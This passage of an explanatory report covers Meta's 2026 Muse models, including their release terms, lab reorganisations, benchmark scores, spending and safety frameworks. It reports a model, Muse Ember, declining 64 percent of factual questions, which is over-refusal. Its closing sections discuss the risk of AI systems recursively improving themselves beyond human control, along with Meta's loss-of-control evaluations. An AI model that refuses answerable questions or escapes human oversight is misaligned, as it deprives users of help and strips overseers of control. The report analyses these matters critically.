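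Meta released its next main model, Muse Spark, as a closed model on April 8, 2026. People could use it on meta.ai and in the Meta AI app, and selected customers got a private preview of the API, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models. Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, had reported that Meta planned open versions but that Wang meant to keep some of the largest models proprietary.

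*Meta Sparks A Price War*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Muse Spark 1.1 was the first model Meta sold through its new Model API, a paid interface for developers. This undercut part of the 2024 letter, because Meta was now selling access to models and a free copy could reduce its sales.

Meta released the first open Muse model, Muse Glimmer, on August 10, 2026. It has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and is small enough to run on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Hugging Face (2026), which hosts the files, lists it under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. Glimmer was the first open release in Meta's main line of models since Llama 4, sixteen months earlier.

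On the same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described it as Meta's most advanced model on the market, and *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that Meta would open it within a few weeks.

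Meta released the model as Muse Spark Open on October 15, three days after it launched Muse Wonder. Meta's research site compares the stronger version of Wonder with Muse Spark 1.3, so the open model was already behind both Wonder and a later version of Spark.

| Model | Date | Who can use it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | Closed: Meta's app and website, with a private developer preview |
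| Muse Spark 1.1 | Before August 2026 | Closed: paid access through the Model API |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10, 2026 | Open: free to download under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | October 12, 2026 | Closed: Model API and Muse Code, Meta's coding tool |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 12, 2026 | Closed: Muse Code subscribers |
| Muse Spark Open (Spark 1.2) | October 15, 2026 | Open: free to download, with limits on commercial use |

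The Rundown's *Meta Muse Wonder* (2026) adds that Wonder Full is available only on the Power and Maximum plans of Muse Code. Meta said Wonder would also come to its personal agent, Muse, starting with subscribers.

Muse Spark Open is a much more substantial release than Glimmer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. It therefore uses about 5 percent of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes it faster and cheaper to run than its full size suggests. The computer must still hold all the parameters in memory. They take up about 816 gigabytes at one byte each, so Meta suggests a home setup of two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes apiece.

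Muse Spark Open has a narrower licence than Glimmer. Meta wrote its own Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers, though not all, use the model for free. The model is therefore open-weight, but not open source in the usual sense.

Tan's article therefore holds up well. Meta took both steps that Wang's group had discussed, though the article never said it would. Anyone who took the article to mean the end of open models at Meta read too much into it, and the phrase "mix of open and closed models" in Meta's reply fairly describes the later policy. Siegler's July 2025 forecast was the most exact. He expected Meta to keep its cutting-edge models closed and selectively open older and smaller ones, as he said Google and Anthropic did.

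### Safety precaution or commercial protection?

Wang has said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for both security and performance reasons, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

Evidence supports the safety explanation. Zuckerberg stated the principle in 2024, when Meta was still releasing its best Llama models and had no paid models to protect. Before opening Muse Spark 1.2, Meta gave it extra safety training and evaluated it for the most severe risks under its own release framework. The company says the model met the required thresholds. Waiting to open a model also gives Meta time to see how people misuse it while the company can still block them.

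The evidence for a commercial motive is stronger. The Times reported the first discussions when Meta was behind and Behemoth had performed poorly. Neither of its summer articles mentions danger as a reason for closing the next model. When Muse Spark launched, The Next Web (2026) argued that an open model gives away technical advances while rivals are trying to close a gap. By October, Meta also had income to protect. Faridi (2026), in *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*, linked Wonder to Meta's effort to earn subscription revenue outside advertising.

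Meta also collects less data when it releases a model openly. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out that one tier of the Model API collects customers' prompts and the model's answers for training. Meta gets no such data when others run the model on their own computers, and competitors may use their copies to train their own models. Closing a model only partly prevents competitors from doing this, since they can also train on answers they buy through the API.

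Commercial motives can favour openness too. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes Meta's return to open models to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses wanting to control the models they use. Nolan suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Kitson also mentions the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk. The exemption could be a reason to release Glimmer, but it is a doubtful reason to release Muse Spark Open, because it applies to truly open-source models and Meta restricts Muse Spark Open's commercial use.

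Zuckerberg's arguments make it harder to accept safety as the whole reason. According to Kitson, he suggested on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Wonder is not entirely secret, since customers can pay to use it, but they cannot download it, inspect its parameters or run it without Meta. If concentrated control of AI is the danger, as he argued in his August essay, then keeping Wonder closed adds to it. He could reply that some abilities are too dangerous to release at all, but OpenAI and Anthropic can make the same case for their closed models.

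## What became of the lab, and how did The Times report it?

Meta Superintelligence Labs took nine months to release its first model. In that time Meta reorganised the division, cut about a fifth of its jobs and lost its best-known scientist. The New York Times reported much of this trouble as it happened, usually citing two or three unnamed people. The lab's results improved from April 2026. In October only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than the lab's strongest model on an independent test. Meta offered the lab's model only to subscribers of its coding tool.

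### Four groups and 600 job cuts

On August 19, 2025, Meta told employees that it was splitting the division into four groups. Isaac and Tan (2025) reported the change in *Mark Zuckerberg shakes up Meta's AI efforts again*, citing two people with knowledge of the situation. According to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, Wang kept TBD Lab, which builds the large language models, LeCun and Rob Fergus ran FAIR together, Friedman ran products, and Aparna Ramani ran infrastructure.

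Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months* reported the four-group plan in The Information days before The Times did, citing three people. In The Times, Isaac and Tan added that some AI executives would probably leave and that Meta was considering shrinking the division, which had grown to thousands of people. Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025) repeats one name from the Times report, Loredana Crisan, a vice president of generative AI.

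Isaac and Tan's sources also expected this reorganisation to be the last for some time, but another followed about two months later. Wang confirmed the new structure in a memo to staff, which Bloomberg quoted. "Superintelligence is coming," he wrote, adding that Meta had to organise around research, products and infrastructure to reach it.

On October 22, Isaac and Tan reported that Meta had cut about 600 of the division's roughly 3,000 jobs. The reprint of their article, The New York Times' *Meta cuts 600 jobs at AI superintelligence labs* (2025), cites two people with knowledge of the matter, who said Meta was reducing bloat left by three years of hiring too fast. It also cites a memo in which Wang similarly argued that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision".

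Meta confirmed the cuts, and AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) credits Axios with the first report. They affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure units. TBD Lab, where most of the expensive recruits worked, had no cuts and kept hiring.

The bloat explanation fits what Isaac and Metz wrote in June about rapid growth and infighting. But the two unnamed sources gave management's view almost word for word, so they only weakly confirm it. People who had just lost their jobs while the newcomers kept theirs might have described the cuts differently.

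### LeCun's departure

In November 2025 LeCun decided to leave Meta after twelve years. The Financial Times had reported the news by November 11. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) covered the memo on November 19 in which he told colleagues he would leave at the end of the year. Meta planned to partner with his start-up.

LeCun's standing at Meta had fallen. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025), he had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, but after the restructuring he reported to Wang. The two also disagreed about the science. LeCun thought large language models were a dead end and wanted to build other kinds of AI, as Futurism recounted, while Wang's job was to build a better one.

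In January 2026 LeCun told the Financial Times that Wang had "no experience with research or how you practice research", according to eWeek's *AI Godfather Slams Meta’s $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss* (2026). LeCun knew the lab from the inside and is well placed to judge a research manager. But he had also lost an argument and much of his rank, and was starting a company based on the opposite scientific approach.

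### The strongest model, or better advertising?

On December 10, 2025, The Times reported friction between Wang and Meta's older executives. *Reports*, by Keegan and Molla, summarised the article for the business site Sherwood. According to unnamed sources, Cox and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wanted Wang's team to train its new model on Instagram and Facebook data so that it would improve the social feeds and the advertising business. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google before thinking about products.

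Cox and Bosworth had a reasonable case. Even a small improvement in advertising brings in money at once. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors cared about better products, more engagement and more ads, and that superintelligent models, if they ever arrived, were just a means to those ends. OpenAI also could not easily match the data from Facebook and Instagram.

Wang argued that Meta should build a general model first and adapt it to products later. A general model can serve many products, including advertising, but one shaped early around feeds and ads may be poor at coding, reasoning or running errands for a user. Meta already had an assistant built on models that trailed its competitors', and more social data would probably not have fixed that. The weakness of his plan was that Meta had to keep spending while it waited longer for any return.

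The dispute was made worse by a planned budget cut. Meta had asked Bosworth to cut $2 billion from Reality Labs, the division he led, which makes smart glasses and virtual-reality products, and planned to spend the money on AI. Meta told The Times that the next year's budget was not final. The sum is small beside Meta's total spending, but Bosworth would be giving up part of his division's budget to fund Wang's work while the two men were arguing.

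Zuckerberg seems to have sided with Wang. Bloomberg reported the same day that Zuckerberg spent much of his time working with TBD Lab. Meta then followed Wang's order, releasing a general model in April 2026 and a consumer agent in September.

### The delayed model

The lab's first big model was code-named Avocado. In January 2026 Bosworth said at Davos that the lab's early internal models were "very good", according to eWeek's *Meta’s Superintelligence Labs Hits First Breakthrough AI Models* (2026). Two months later The Times reported that Avocado was not good enough to release.

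The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* summarises the Times article of March 12, which cited three people familiar with the matter. Meta had planned to release Avocado in mid-March but postponed it until at least May. In internal tests, the model beat Meta's previous one and Google's Gemini 2.5 but fell short of Gemini 3.0 and the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing. Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini but had not reached a decision.

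Reuters had its own source, who also placed the model between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 and expected it in May or June. This makes the performance claim one of the better supported in The Times's coverage of the lab. It does not contradict Bosworth, since a model can be much better than Llama 4 and still trail Google's.

But Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, less than four weeks after the article. Peers, in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*, connected the release to the delay The Times had reported. If Muse Spark was Avocado, as the timing suggests, it came out at least three weeks earlier than the sources expected. Either the sources were too pessimistic or Meta changed its plans. Meta's shares rose 6.5 percent that day, although Peers noted that the whole market was up strongly.

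### How good are the Muse models?

Meta said it had rebuilt its training systems from the ground up in nine months. It claimed that Muse Spark could match Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier Meta model, with less than a tenth of the computing power, according to Fortune (2026). Maverick had been widely considered a disappointment, so the comparison is better evidence of efficiency than of how Meta ranks against its competitors. In June, Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark the company's "most credible AI model yet".

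Meta's later models can be compared with competitors' on the Intelligence Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The figures below come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026), and Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

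| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Competitors at the time | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3, maximum effort | 62 | Behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 | Selected partners |
| October 13 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; Claude Sonnet 5.5: 56; GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Muse Code subscribers |
| November 9 | Muse Wonder, maximum effort | 44 | None given | Developers and Muse Code users |
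| November 9 | Muse Ember, maximum effort | 36 | Claude Haiku 5.5: 36 | Developers and Muse Code users |

Scores from different months are not comparable, so only the order within each month is informative. Artificial Analysis probably made the index harder in between. Otherwise, the scores would mean that Muse Wonder Full was weaker than the Spark model it followed, which is unlikely.

In mid-October, only Claude Opus 5.5 ranked above Muse Wonder Full in that order. No model from OpenAI or Google scored higher than Meta's, so Meta was a serious competitor that month.

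Meta's best scores also came from models that few people could use. This resembles the Llama 4 leaderboard controversy, though this time Meta was open about who could use each version.

When Meta announced Muse Wonder, it addressed the suspicion that models do well on popular benchmarks and badly elsewhere. It plotted each model's score on the kinds of task Meta had targeted late in training against its score on other tasks. Muse Wonder Full did better on the other tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model, which is the model before that late training. The result supports Wang's side of the December argument, but Meta chose both sets of tasks.

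Meta was more clearly competitive among low-cost models. Muse Ember scored the same as Claude Haiku 5.5 on the index but cost $0.14 per task, compared with $0.41 for Haiku and $6.95 for Muse Wonder. Ember's main weakness is knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that it answered 21.1 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 34.7 percent for Haiku, mostly because it declined to answer 64 percent of them.

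The personal agent, also called Muse, gave Meta its first popular success with the new models. It came out in the United States on September 8 and became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. The research firm Sensor Tower counted more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to Witman. Downloads don't measure regular use, however, and Meta can promote a new app to the billions of people who use its other apps.

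### What it cost

Meta's capital spending, most of it now for data centers and chips, was $72.2 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, and it then raised the bottom of the range with each quarterly report. Witman put the range at $130 billion to $145 billion in mid-October, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, put it at $135 billion to $145 billion in November.

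The Times slightly overstated the increase. Its article of May 20, which ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), described the forecast of the time, $125 billion to $145 billion, as more than double the 2025 figure. Double would be:

$72.2 billion × 2 = $144.4 billion

Only the top of the range reaches that. Still, Meta planned to increase its spending by at least $50 billion from the year before, more than three times what it paid for its stake in Scale AI.

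Zuckerberg committed the money before he knew whether the lab could produce a good model. "We haven't seen the models yet," he told the podcast Cheeky Pint, recalling the end of 2025, when he was about to commit "$100 billion, $200 billion". Wang said on the same podcast that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took him aside many times at an executive gathering in Hawaii to tell him that the model had to work and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

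### The doubts of 2025

Isaac and Metz wrote in June 2025 that Wang was not known for deep technical expertise. Some of Meta's staff shared the concern, since Scale prepared data and did not build models. The Muse models weaken the concern that a lab under Wang would fail, but they do not show that he is a good researcher. According to Witman, Zuckerberg needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs, and a research record matters less for that job. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the improvement came from Wang, from scientists such as Shengjia Zhao, or from the computing power.

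The complaint that Meta had no clear mission is now much weaker. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" was vague in July 2025, but by September 2026 people could download an agent that did something like what he had described. It is not yet clear whether the agent can earn back the investment, because the evidence so far covers only early downloads.

It is still unclear whether Meta is a good place to do this work. In a May 2026 article, The Times described a company in turmoil. Meta was laying off 8,000 people and moving another 7,000 to AI projects, together about a fifth of its 78,000 employees. More than 1,000 employees had signed a petition against a program that tracked their work to collect data for training AI. A new team of about 2,000 people would turn that data into AI tools, and some workers called the transfers to it a "Draft" because they could not refuse.

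The reporters drew on 13 current and former employees, a copy of an invitation to layoff-eve drinks, and a recording in which Bosworth told staff, "It's all bad. I'm not going to try to sugarcoat that." This sourcing is much stronger than the "people close to him" cited in June 2025, but it mostly concerns the rest of Meta. TBD Lab sat apart from the upheaval and may have benefited from it. The reporting raises more doubt about Meta as a place for a researcher to spend ten years than about its ability to build a strong model within a year.

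### Wang's warning and Meta's safety documents

On November 22, 2026, Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". He was reacting to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had announced a proof, made with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang expected models to become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors without human limits.

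Lichtenberg reports that the post drew more than 8 million views in half a day and alarmed people on both the left and the right. Jon Favreau, President Obama's former chief speechwriter, wanted elected officials to stop the leading labs from giving up control. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, asked how many more such warnings it would take. Wang answered that he had been arguing against fatalism. He rejected the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely, and he wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

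Wang cited Meta's decision to delay the launch of its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg's call to use most computing power for customers rather than for AI that improves itself, as evidence that leaders can choose. Neither comes close to addressing the danger he described. Delaying one launch does not limit what the lab may build, and using most of the computing power for customers still allows a great deal of automated research. His warning is still worth taking seriously, because he runs one of the labs in question and has a commercial interest in calming people down.

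On April 8, 2026, the day it released Muse Spark, Meta replaced its published safety rules with a stricter set, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The framework covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. The earlier rules did not include loss of control. Meta tests each model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards, and then judges the risk that remains.

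Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the residual risk acceptable for use inside the Meta AI assistant. In July, Meta (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1's loss-of-control abilities "moderate or lower." Agents also bring more ordinary dangers because they act in a user's name. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains how the agent works so that users can judge how far to trust it. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the protections for the newer model. Meta says Wonder checks with the user before it takes important actions.

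These documents are a clear improvement on what Meta had published by the summer of 2025. But Meta sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides on the release, and more than $100 billion a year depends on the outcome. The July rating also covers only one model at one time. Wang's warning was about systems that do AI research by themselves, and we can infer little about such systems from a "moderate or lower" score for Muse Spark 1.1.
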